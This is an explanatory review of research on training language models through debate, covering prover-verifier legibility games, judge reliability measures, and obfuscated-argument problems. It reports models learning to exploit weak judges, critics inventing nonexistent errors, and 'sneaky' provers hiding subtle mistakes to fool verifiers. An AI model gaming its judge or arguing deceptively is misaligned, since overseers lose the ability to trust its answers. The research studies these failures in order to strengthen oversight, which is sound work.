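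The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. Each question received 24 verdicts in the simultaneous debates, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side, regardless of which models were debating. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced the verdicts. If the judge and the debaters tended to share opinions, which is likely on dilemmas with an obvious answer, a debater arguing for its belief was often defending what the judge already thought, and could win even against a better argument. The Elo ratings don't separate this effect from any difficulty in arguing insincerely, so they are weak evidence for their conclusion that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

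Carro and colleagues also let models choose which side to defend after describing a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief. One model that had put professional duty ahead of retribution, for example, faced a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer, but rarely switched without such a description.

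Letting a model choose its side doesn't ensure that it defends what it believes, because a model told to win may pick the answer it predicts the judge will accept. Open-choice debate can push the model towards right answers only if the opponent makes wrong ones harder to defend.

### Telling the proposer to give wrong answers

Telling a model to defend a wrong answer has less effect if the model can get more reward by disobeying. In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to solve the problem in its private reasoning, then show the judge a convincing solution with a subtle error, such as a wrong sign, and an incorrect final answer. The proposer was still rewarded for the judge's votes for whatever answer it gave, so it could ignore the instruction and be rewarded for a right answer. A debater with an assigned side gains nothing by abandoning it, because its reward depends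 on the judge accepting that side.

At the start of training, the model followed the instruction, and its accuracy was much lower than usual. It often jumped to answers that its own working didn't support, and it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and just solved the problems. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a normally prompted proposer trained with the same method. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it was easier to win by solving the problem correctly than by disguising an error.

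The proposer recovered even without an opponent, so the recovery can't be credited to debate. Persuasion-only training also taught the proposer to ignore the instruction, but it then learned to exploit the judge, as it had with the normal prompt. Debate again produced a higher peak accuracy and kept the judge's verdicts more reliable.

In another run, Kenton's group weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They also told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. Even after training, this critic claimed arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge believed it. Training probably failed to stop this because the instruction to attack right solutions was consistent with the critic's reward. The judge's verdicts were less reliable than in debates with normal prompts, but the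 proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues caution that prompting a model to misbehave is a relatively mild test. The prompt changes what the model writes at first, but not the weights that let it solve the problems. Reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reinforce, and a model that follows the prompt imperfectly will still produce some. If earlier training had taught the model to give wrong answers, it might produce far fewer right ones, and it could recover more slowly or not at all. Kenton and colleagues left tests of learned misbehaviour to future work.

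## How well does a model trained for correct answers argue?

Training for correct answers doesn't score how a solution reads, so only experiments can show how it affects a model's explanations. Some researchers have trained a model for correctness and then tested how easily a reader can check its solutions. This covers only part of arguing, because nobody attacks the solutions and the model never has to reply. Other researchers have put capable models straight into debates, which tests more of the skill. But those models had already been through many kinds of training, and it's hard to say which kind taught them to argue.

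### Correct solutions that people struggle to check

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

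To measure the effect on readers, the team gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. They could reliably tell the two apart when the solutions came from the model before this training. With solutions from the trained model, they were slower and less accurate, especially on questions the model couldn't answer consistently, where readers most need to be able to check.

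The time limit probably makes the problem look worse than it is, since a long solution is hard to check in 45 seconds even if every step is clear. But length can't fully explain the problem if the text had stopped making sense.

### Training a model against a small verifier

Kirchner's group then tried to train for legibility directly. They call a solution method legible to a verifier if the model's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them (completeness), and if no similar adversarial model can produce a wrong solution that the verifier accepts (soundness). Real models can only approximate these conditions.

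The training used a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prompt gave the prover either a helpful role, in which it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, or a "sneaky" role, in which the solutions had to be incorrect but still accepted. In each round, the researchers first used known answers to train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, including solutions that provers had written in earlier rounds. Then they trained a new prover against that verifier.

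For each question, the prover wrote a batch of solutions and the verifier scored them. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the batch average. Let s be +1 if the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −1 if it doesn't. The reward was

R = s × V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

A correct solution that scores 0.5 above average earns the helpful prover 0.5, and an incorrect solution with the same score earns it −0.5. But a correct solution that scores below average earns −1, less than the convincing incorrect one. Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincingness ahead of correctness because training worked better that way. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles. The team suspects that the verifier then learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors.

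Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people checked its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, it solved substantially more problems than the original model, and its solutions were just as easy to check. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that researchers call a legibility tax.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. This part of the evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. The same pilot included a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, and its solutions did not become significantly easier for people to judge.

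The method also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computing power as the prover's. At 1/10,000, training became unstable, and the prover ended up weak, with solutions that were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions were again hard to read.

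Some of the legibility tax may come from how Kirchner's group set up the training. The reward penalized correct solutions that the verifier scored as unconvincing. The same weights were also trained for the sneaky role, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dipped at the end of each round. The model also had to work out the answer and present it in the same text. The group suggest letting one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution for a reader.

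Kim and Lee (2026) propose a training game built on this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver for correctness and freeze it. A separate "translator" then learns to turn the solver's work into a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answer. This could avoid the legibility tax, but it does not rely on transfer from correctness training, because the translator learns to explain through separate training.

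### Has the result held for newer models?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits the same pattern, since its reasoning was effective but hard to read. Two 2026 studies measured legibility more systematically, with mixed results.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, compared the same small models before and after training for correct answers. Their main results are for a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks such as geometry problems and matrix manipulation. They deleted the final answer from the model's reasoning and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once with only the reasoning and once with the question as well. If both attempts gave the same answer, the reasoning counted as sufficient. If they differed, the reasoning had probably left out something a reader needed.

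Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. It rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and tended to fall substantially where the gain was smaller. On the geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met, so a reader could follow the calculation. On matrix manipulation, its accuracy could improve even as its reasoning was reduced to a vague plan.

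Yu and colleagues think this happened because the model could solve many of the tasks without writing out any reasoning. To check, they trained another copy to answer directly. This copy did about as well or better on the tasks where the reasoning had become least informative. A model that can solve a task this way has never had to produce an argument for its answer, so it is poorly prepared for a debate.

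The researchers avoided this loss by adding rewards for sufficient reasoning and for answers that depended on the reasoning. Both improved, and accuracy matched that of ordinary correctness training, so there was no legibility tax. But the reader in this study was chosen to be strong, whereas a debate judge is usually weaker than the debaters and might still be unable to follow the reasoning. The researchers also acknowledge that the measure is lenient, because reasoning can pass without containing every necessary step.

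In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how much a model's reasoning helps weaker models. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They then gave two much smaller models increasing portions of the reasoning, from the first few per cent to the whole, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. A high average across these portions means that the reasoning helps a weak reader from early on.

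More accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful to the small models (a rank correlation of −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The length of the reasoning didn't explain this. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of the 12 for helpfulness. However, the third and fourth most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third, so high accuracy doesn't rule out legible reasoning. The correlation can't show what correctness training did to any of the models, because they also differ in size, training data and many other ways.

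The 2024 finding has therefore held only in a weaker form. Training for correctness can make a model's reasoning harder to follow, but this depends on the task, and an extra reward can prevent it. Both 2026 studies scored the reasoning a model writes on its way to an answer, which the judge never sees in many debates, and neither tested arguments written for a judge. A model whose reasoning is hard to follow might still present a clear case afterwards.

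### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge find the truth?

If arguing were a by-product of general ability, stronger models should be better debaters. For debate to be useful, they should also improve more at defending right answers than wrong ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested this with science-fiction stories. As in Radhakrishnan's experiments, only the debaters could read the text, and a program checked their quotations.

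Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models without training them. To strengthen a debater, they usually had it write several versions of each argument, up to 16 in the main tests, and used another model to pick the most persuasive. They also tried having a model criticise each draft so that the debater could revise it. This helped less, which they took as a sign that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument.

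Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall Elo rating. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With the strongest debaters, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had no arguments to read. When one model debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy is the win rate of the side with the right answer, so 76% corresponds to an Elo lead of about 200 points for that side. When a single consultant replaced the two debaters, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

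The study also shows a gap between answering and arguing. A model judge that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. A judge that relied on debaters with access to the story, but couldn't read it itself, answered 76% correctly. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because one debater was always trying to mislead the judge. But when the researchers read the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

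The debaters' skill is hard to credit to any one kind of training. Persuasiveness depended mostly on which underlying model a debater used, and those models differed in many ways. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo for debate improved it, but it didn't outperform Claude 2.0. All the models in the main tournament date from 2023, before answer-correctness training became a standard stage of development, so much of their skill probably came from other sources. Honesty training may also have mattered, as in Kenton's 2024 test, since debaters defending a wrong answer often conceded. The researchers reduced these concessions by using the most plausible wrong answer, but any that remained would make the truth look easier to defend than it is.

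### The link breaks down in mathematics

Kenton's 2024 study found no clear link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. A later replication found the same with grade-school mathematics. It paired 100 questions with invented wrong answers and false proofs, and used seven models as debaters and four as judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

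The replication also found signs that judges prefer debaters that resemble them. The GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and a small Llama judge sided most often with a larger Llama. A debater's high rating may therefore partly reflect a style it shares with the judge, which would not make the judge more accurate.

One likely reason for the difference between the two settings is that a verified quotation in the reading task gives the judge a new fact that it can trust without much thought. Khan's group found that judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote. In mathematics, a debater can offer only steps of reasoning, which help only if the judge can tell good steps from bad ones. The comparison is imperfect because the mathematics debates had one turn instead of three and used different models. Radhakrishnan's experiments also showed that the link can fail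 even when debaters have information that the judge lacks.

The mathematics result is the more relevant of the two to training a model to answer correctly. Developers use this training heavily on mathematics, where the model will usually have no verified quotations to support its solution.

### A stronger debater, with people and models as judges

The debaters in those experiments are weak by the standards of 2026. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on both sides of every debate. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about science and technology, each with one true claim and one false. The claims in one pair differed on whether the Frontier supercomputer was the first public machine to reach a billion billion calculations per second or had only reached an earlier milestone.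 Judges and debaters had access to the same material, so the judges were at a disadvantage in what they knew and how well they could reason, not in what they could read.

Each judge chose a claim, read a three-round debate with turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The table gives the share of correct choices before and after the debate. The model judges here were not told what to believe beforehand.

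| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People who heard from a single consultant did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining the votes of several people who had read the debate worked better than relying on one person. With votes weighted by confidence, groups went from 45.8% to 65.3%.

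The gain for individual people is evidence for debate, but weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. Judging from the percentages, only about 92 people took part in this condition. They started well below 50%, although the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. Some of the rise may therefore be recovery from an unlucky start, since people who simply guessed again would have moved towards 50%. With a group this size, the final figure of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and it isn't clearly different from the 48.8% that people reached with a consultant.

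The model judges showed no general gain. Carro and colleagues point out that most of them probably knew many of the facts already, which left little room for improvement. That can't explain why Gemma-3-4B did much worse after reading the debates, falling to roughly chance. The arguments for the false claims seem to have overridden what it knew. In other tests, the researchers told the judges to start from a true or a false general belief about the topic. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

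### What the debates can't show about correctness training

Carro's group did no training, and they don't describe Claude Opus 4.5 as a model trained for debate. Their result suggests that a capable general-purpose model can argue well enough to help people with unfamiliar facts, but it doesn't show where that ability came from. Before its release, such a model is trained on vast amounts of human argument and then goes through several kinds of further training, only one of which is rewards for correct answers. The study didn't compare the model with a version trained without that reward.

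The researchers also chose not to report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have picked the true claims itself. They argue that accuracy isn't the only ability a debater needs, because even an accurate model has to argue against its own answer when it is assigned a false claim. That is reasonable for a study of judges, but without this figure we can't compare how well the model answers with how well it argues.

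Judge accuracy is a poor measure of debating skill when the same model plays both sides. If training improved the model's defense of true and false claims equally, the judge's accuracy might not change. If the model argued badly for true claims and even worse for false ones, the judge could still be very accurate. To see whether a model has become a better debater, researchers have to match it against a different opponent, as Khan's group did in their tournament.

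None of these studies tested the same model as a debater before and after training it to answer correctly. Kirchner's and Yu's groups compared a model with an earlier version of itself, but their models faced no opponent. Khan's and Carro's groups, which did run debates, used either different models or a single model that had already been trained.

The missing comparison could favor either kind of training. Training for correct answers may make a model better than its judge at spotting wrong ones, as the useful critics in Elasky's experiments were. But it can also leave the model with less practice at explaining its reasons.

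## Does training to win debates make a model's answers more accurate?

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained one model with each of the three rewards and measured how often its answers were right. On competition-style mathematics, debate training produced more accurate answers than persuasion-only training, but less accurate ones than answer-correctness training. Another group found the same order when the judge was much weaker than the players, though it ran each method once.

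### The set-up

Every run began with a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the persuasion-only and debate runs, the reward depended on eight votes from a fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model from the same family.

In the debate runs, the critic wrote one critique and the proposer could not reply. Because both roles used the same weights, an update that improved the critic also changed the proposer.

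The critic could reason privately at any length, but the critique it showed the judge had to be short. Three of the four debate runs limited the critique to 50, 100 and 150 words, respectively. The fourth used the attacking prompt instead of the honest-broker one.

In preliminary runs without a limit on critique length, the critic learned to sway the judge with long critiques, and accuracy collapsed. The main result therefore applies only to debate with a 150-word limit on critiques, which may be too short to explain a subtle error.

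Two published transcripts show what the critic can change. Late in persuasion-only training, the proposer worked on a puzzle in which a boss drops nine numbered letters onto a pile during the day, in order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first. It then counted only the possible sets of the first seven letters still in the pile, and answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type it after some of the older letters, and the correct answer is 704. The judge retraced the proposer's steps, made the same assumption and accepted the answer.

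In a debate run, the proposer had to find the smallest possible product of two sums of ratios of three positive numbers, given that the sums add up to 8. It showed that one sum had to be at least about 3.62 and calculated the product at that value, which is about 15.86. The critic objected that no three positive numbers give those sums. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the proposer's answer was too close for the judge to have spotted the mistake from its size.

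### The 45% figure

The table shows each method's peak accuracy on validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training.

| Training | What the reward depends on | Runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-only | Judge's votes on the solution | 3 | 72.6% | Fell |
| Debate | Judge's votes on the solution and critique | 4 | 74.7% | Held |
| Answer-correctness | Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Levelled off |

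Kenton and colleagues summarise the result as the share of a gap that debate recovers. Persuasion-only training marks the bottom of the gap and answer-correctness training the top:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

Of every 1,000 problems, the model solved about 726 after persuasion-only training, 747 after debate training (21 more) and 773 after answer-correctness training (another 26 more). The percentage doesn't measure how much the model improved over the whole of training, because the formula doesn't include the model's starting accuracy.

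Dividing by a small gap also makes the percentage sensitive to small errors. The share recovered would be 23% if debate's true peak were one point lower and 66% if it were one point higher. A one-point error in the answer-correctness figure would change the share to 37% or 57%, depending on the direction of the error. The safer claim is that debate gained about two points.

### After the peak

Comparing the methods by peak accuracy favors persuasion-only training, because its accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's votes kept improving. Under debate training, accuracy rose until about 40% of the way through the run and then stayed near its highest level. Debate's advantage grew as both methods ran longer.

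The researchers could find the peak of each run only because they had the answers. A developer who uses a judge because no answer key exists would see the reward rising and have no obvious reason to stop training. Kenton and colleagues think debate's main practical benefit is that its accuracy holds as training continues, so the developer doesn't have to stop at the right moment. How much a developer would gain depends on when they would otherwise have stopped, so the gain can't be measured by comparing peaks.

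Debate training also took longer to reach its peak. Some delay is expected, because about half of each batch trained the critic's turn instead of the proposer's.

### Tracking the judge

To see why accuracy fell in one case and held in the other, Kenton's group followed the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. The calculation starts with four counts. True positives (TP) are right answers that the judge accepts, and false negatives (FN) are right answers that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are wrong answers that it accepts. The coefficient is

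MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Its lowest value is −1, when every verdict is wrong. The group summed the four counts over neighbouring training steps before applying the formula, so that steps with more samples had more weight.

To illustrate what the coefficient detects, suppose the judge reads 1,000 solutions early in training and 1,000 late in training, and 750 in each set are correct.

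| Invented example | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 700 | 740 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 100 | 220 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 150 | 30 |
| Share of solutions accepted | 80% | 96% |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 77% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The proposer's reward rises from 80% to 96%, although the proposer solves no more problems. Judge accuracy falls by only eight points, because most answers are right and the judge accepts nearly all of them. The Matthews coefficient falls by more than half, because the judge has almost stopped rejecting wrong answers.

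This weakens training by reducing the advantage of being right. In the same counts, the judge accepts 93% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones early on, so expected reward is about 0.53 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Later, it accepts 99% and 88%, and the difference is only about 0.11. A confident tone or a familiar layout could easily raise expected reward by more than that, and training would then reinforce the style instead of the mathematics.

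The coefficient also has a weakness, since it can fall even when the judge gets no worse. If the early judge kept the same acceptance rates but 950 of the 1,000 answers were right, its coefficient would be 0.40 instead of 0.58. A rise in right answers can't explain the decline that Kenton's group saw late in persuasion-only training, because the model was getting fewer answers right by then. Both the coefficient and accuracy held up much better in the debate runs.

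### How secure is a two-point difference?

Only one of the eight training runs in the comparison trained the model for answer correctness. That run produced the 77.3% at the upper end of the gap, so the study can't show how much this figure would vary if the researchers trained the model again.

The three persuasion-only runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The four debate runs differed in their word limits or critic prompt, and Kenton's group pooled them into one figure. The group found that the debate runs followed similar curves and varied about as much as the persuasion-only runs did, so pooling them is reasonable. But four variants of a method are weaker evidence than four repeats of the version a developer would use.

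The group also estimated the probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that the estimate is overconfident. The calculation treats every answer as an independent trial, but the model answered the same questions several times, and answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. In a hypothetical case with eight answers to each of 125 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 222 independent ones. For an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is then about 2.9 points instead of 1.4, and the difference between debate and persuasion-only training is smaller than 2.9 points. Comparing the methods question by question would recover some precision, because the same questions are hard under both methods.

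How the researchers chose each peak adds a smaller bias. They searched each run for its best stretch on the validation problems and reported accuracy from that same stretch, so lucky streaks raise the reported accuracy. A run that stays near its maximum for a long time has more chances of a lucky streak than one that peaks briefly and declines. The bias therefore probably favours debate over persuasion-only training, although the study doesn't provide a way to measure it.

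A difference in learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, is harder to dismiss. Kenton's group cut it to a quarter for debate. Smaller updates can make training more stable and delay the point at which a model learns to exploit its judge, so some of debate's durability could come from the lower learning rate instead of the critic. A persuasion-only run at the same reduced rate would help show how much, particularly if it ran long enough to make up for the smaller updates.

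None of these problems suggests that debate made the answers worse. The decline under persuasion-only training appeared in every set-up tested and is better established than the two-point difference between the peaks.

### How debate could improve answers

If the gain is real, it could have at least three causes. The critic may make the reward more accurate, the model may learn something useful from practising criticism, and the proposer may improve because it has to explain its answers.

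Kenton and colleagues favour the explanation that debate makes the reward more truthful. They suggest that the model goes on learning mathematics, instead of turning to persuasion, because the judge stays reliable for longer under debate. The Matthews coefficient is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since clearer solutions from the proposers, for example, could produce both more accurate answers and more reliable verdicts.

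Whether a critic makes the reward more accurate also depends on what the critic knows. Elasky and colleagues found, with untrained players, that a critic improves a weak judge's verdicts only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. Kenton's critics could learn to do this from the true labels, but late in ordinary debate training they rarely admitted that a solution was right. When a critic objects to nearly everything, the fact that it objects gives the judge almost no information. The judge can then benefit only from the content of the objections, and only if it can tell real flaws from invented ones.

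In one transcript, the proposer correctly found both values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, but the critic claimed that it had mishandled the case where the first term is zero. The judge checked the algebra, found that the proposer had handled that case properly, and accepted the solution. If the judge had made such checks less often, the same critic could have made the reward less accurate.

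*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a theoretical study, concludes that learning through debate is brittle. If the verifier's feedback is even somewhat unreliable, accuracy may fall disproportionately. The study also shows that competition between debaters can work less well than cooperation. Debate still helped when Kenton's judge was far from perfect, so unreliable feedback doesn't always cancel the benefit. But that result comes from one judge on one kind of problem, so it doesn't show how much unreliability the method can tolerate.

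### Practice in criticism

Unlike persuasion-only training, debate training also trains the model to look for mistakes, because the proposer and critic share weights. Getting better at finding mistakes in finished solutions might help the model catch more of its own while it is still reasoning.

Evidence from a different kind of training makes it plausible that learning to win debates improves accuracy. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compared models trained only to solve problems with models trained only to judge their own solutions. The models trained to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, and sometimes better. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scored 65.6% on 500 mathematics problems after training to judge, compared with 59.6% after training to solve. On the harder OlympiadBench problems, the scores were 32.1%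 and 27.4%. The models trained to judge also used much shorter reasoning.

Transfer from problem-solving to judging was much weaker than the reverse. When models got better at solving problems, their judging did not improve as much, even on the same task. This is a reason to doubt that training a model only to answer correctly would make it a good critic.

But a model learning to verify its own work has to reach the right verdict, which sometimes means approving a solution, whereas the critic in debate training earns reward only from rejections. Kenton's critics learned to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped, which might help them solve problems. They also learned to complain about supposed ambiguities in the question, such as whether its numbers had to be real, which seems unlikely to help.

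Sharing weights could even make answers less accurate, since Kenton and colleagues point out that learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Separate weights would prevent this interference, but they would double the memory needed for the models and remove any benefit to the proposer from practising criticism. If the interference outweighed that benefit, debate with separate weights might produce more accurate answers than the study found.

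Kenton's group came close to testing this with the B-judge critic, which learned from the true labels and had much the same practice as the models trained to judge their own work. They reported how well it performed as a critic, but not whether it had become better at solving problems. They could have checked by giving it new problems and comparing its accuracy with the original model's.

### Pressure to explain

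Debate training can encourage a proposer to write down steps it might otherwise skip. The critic often convinced the judge by pointing to a missing step, so a proposer that left gaps was likely to lose reward. Writing the steps out may reveal that one of them doesn't work. In the secretary puzzle, for instance, the proposer might have caught its mistake if it had needed to justify when letter 9 arrived.

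Persuasion-only training also puts some pressure on a model to explain its solutions clearly, since a judge may reject a solution it can't follow. Any advantage debate gains from better explanations must therefore come from the extra pressure the critic adds.

Some results also cast doubt on whether this pressure explains much of the gain. Even late in debate training, the proposer still took shortcuts. The researchers tried persuasion-only training with solutions in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than it did without this format. They suspect that the format diverted effort from the mathematics. The legibility tax in the experiments by Kirchner's group suggests a similar trade-off.

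However, a fixed format differs from pressure from an opponent, because the numbered steps applied to every solution, whether or not it needed them, while a critic can concentrate on the step that is missing. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure whether solutions became easier to check during debate training, and whether that happened before or after the answers improved. Kenton's group measured whether the final answer was correct but not how good the explanation was.

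### Why the comparison can't separate these explanations

Debate training differed from persuasion-only training in three ways at once: it had a better-informed judge, gave the model practice in criticism and put more pressure on it to explain. A single comparison between the two can't separate the effects of these changes from each other or from any effect of the lower learning rate. Two of the changes could have helped while the third did harm.

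In a preliminary experiment, Kenton's group replaced the learning critic with static critics. Accuracy was no better than with persuasion-only training, and sometimes worse. The group concludes that the proposer and critic have to learn together.

The experiment doesn't favour any of the three explanations, because they all predict that a static critic would be less useful. A model facing a static critic gets no practice in criticism. The static critic also can't adapt when the proposer finds a new way to fool the judge, so training rewards true answers less reliably. Nor can it learn to notice new gaps in the proposer's explanations.

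The best way to train the model depends on where the benefit comes from. If it comes from a more truthful reward, developers could keep the critic's and proposer's weights separate without losing the benefit. If it comes from practice in criticism, the two would need to share weights, or developers could skip the debate and train the model to check solutions wherever answer keys exist. If it comes from the need to explain, a judge who demands complete explanations might provide much of the benefit that the critic does.

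### What the accuracy figures measure

All the accuracy figures are for the proposer's opening turn, before the critic writes anything. This suits the method's purpose, because Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only that opening answer when people use the model, and to discard the critic. They are even willing to let the critic lie if its attacks lead to better opening answers.

However, the opening turn was still part of a debate. The standard prompt tells the proposer that an opponent will look for any possible error, and that the judge may be less capable than the proposer and will rely on its explanation. The researchers list only one other opening prompt, which instructs the proposer to give a wrong answer and also mentions the judge and opponent. They list no prompt that simply asks the question, and they report no test with one.

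The prompt alone probably doesn't explain why one method did better than the other, because the proposers in both apparently received the same warning. In the persuasion-only transcript about the secretary, the proposer imagined how the critic would respond, although no critic was taking part.

The missing test, which would require no further training, is to give the trained models the same held-out problems without the debate instructions. It matters more for how people would use the model, because someone who asks a mathematics question won't usually mention an opponent or a judge. If debate training improved the model's ability to solve problems, the gain should appear in this test as well. If it mainly taught the model to answer more carefully when the prompt mentions an opponent, some or all of the gain could disappear.

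## What does an opponent add to training a model to persuade?

Debate training adds a critic who gains by objecting. This should make false answers less profitable than in persuasion-only training if four things hold:

- The judge can follow the exchange and decide the point on which it turns.
- When an answer is false, the critic can find a flaw and show it to the judge.
- Refuting a lie is easier than sustaining it.
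- Training brings both players close to their best play.

### The case for an opponent

A judge doesn't need to understand a whole solution to settle a dispute about it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that proposes a large software change. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step to defend its result. The critic then disputes a single step, a call to a software library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. When the critic replies that the live system runs a different version, the judge only has to check the version number.

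Narrowing a dispute this way leaves the judge much less to check. If an argument has a million steps and each round halves the disputed part, only one step is left for the judge after about 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a mathematical model of debate, a judge limited to short calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE. This class includes problems thought to need far more calculation than the judge could do alone. The proof assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

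Narrowing favours the truth only if lies are hard to keep up. A proposer who lies about one function has to keep its later statements consistent with the lie, while the critic needs only one contradiction that the judge can see. In an early report on training debaters, NYU's Alignment Research Group predicted that a model trained with an opponent would avoid arguments it expected the opponent to defeat, and that a model trained without one would be more willing to use plausible falsehoods. In the group's first experiments, which allowed one speech per side, training led to longer and more accurate quotations, but the group found no clear evidence of the larger behaviour changes it had predicted.

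The players also have to learn to play well, since a false answer loses reward only once the critic can expose it.

### Flaws that neither player can find

The main objection, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, is that a proposer can split a false argument into so many parts that neither player can find the false part, even though both know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

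Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example about prime numbers. Suppose the proposer claims that a number x is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. Both players can quickly learn that x is not prime by running the Miller-Rabin test, but the test doesn't produce the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The proposer divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, and the critic has to pick a false one. If the critic picks a range without a factor, everything the proposer then says about that range is true, and the proposer wins.

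The critic in this example can tell right answers from wrong ones but can't locate the error in an argument. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, over six levels, and only one claim at the bottom is false, a critic who picks at random finds it on average once in a million debates. In nearly all the others, the reward reinforces the false answer.

The problem also arose outside number theory, unplanned, in earlier experiments on debate. One way to avoid it, from the 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, is to make the proposer write out the full argument in a form that a person could check. For the software example, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The honest player can then win efficiently, but the players can no longer examine only a small part of a long argument.

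### Letting the critic be unsure

Prover-estimator debate is another response to the problem. The prover takes the proposer's role, and the estimator replaces the critic. The estimator only has to judge how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

The prover first answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes. The prover then splits its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. At that point the prover's reward is

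s × (v − p)

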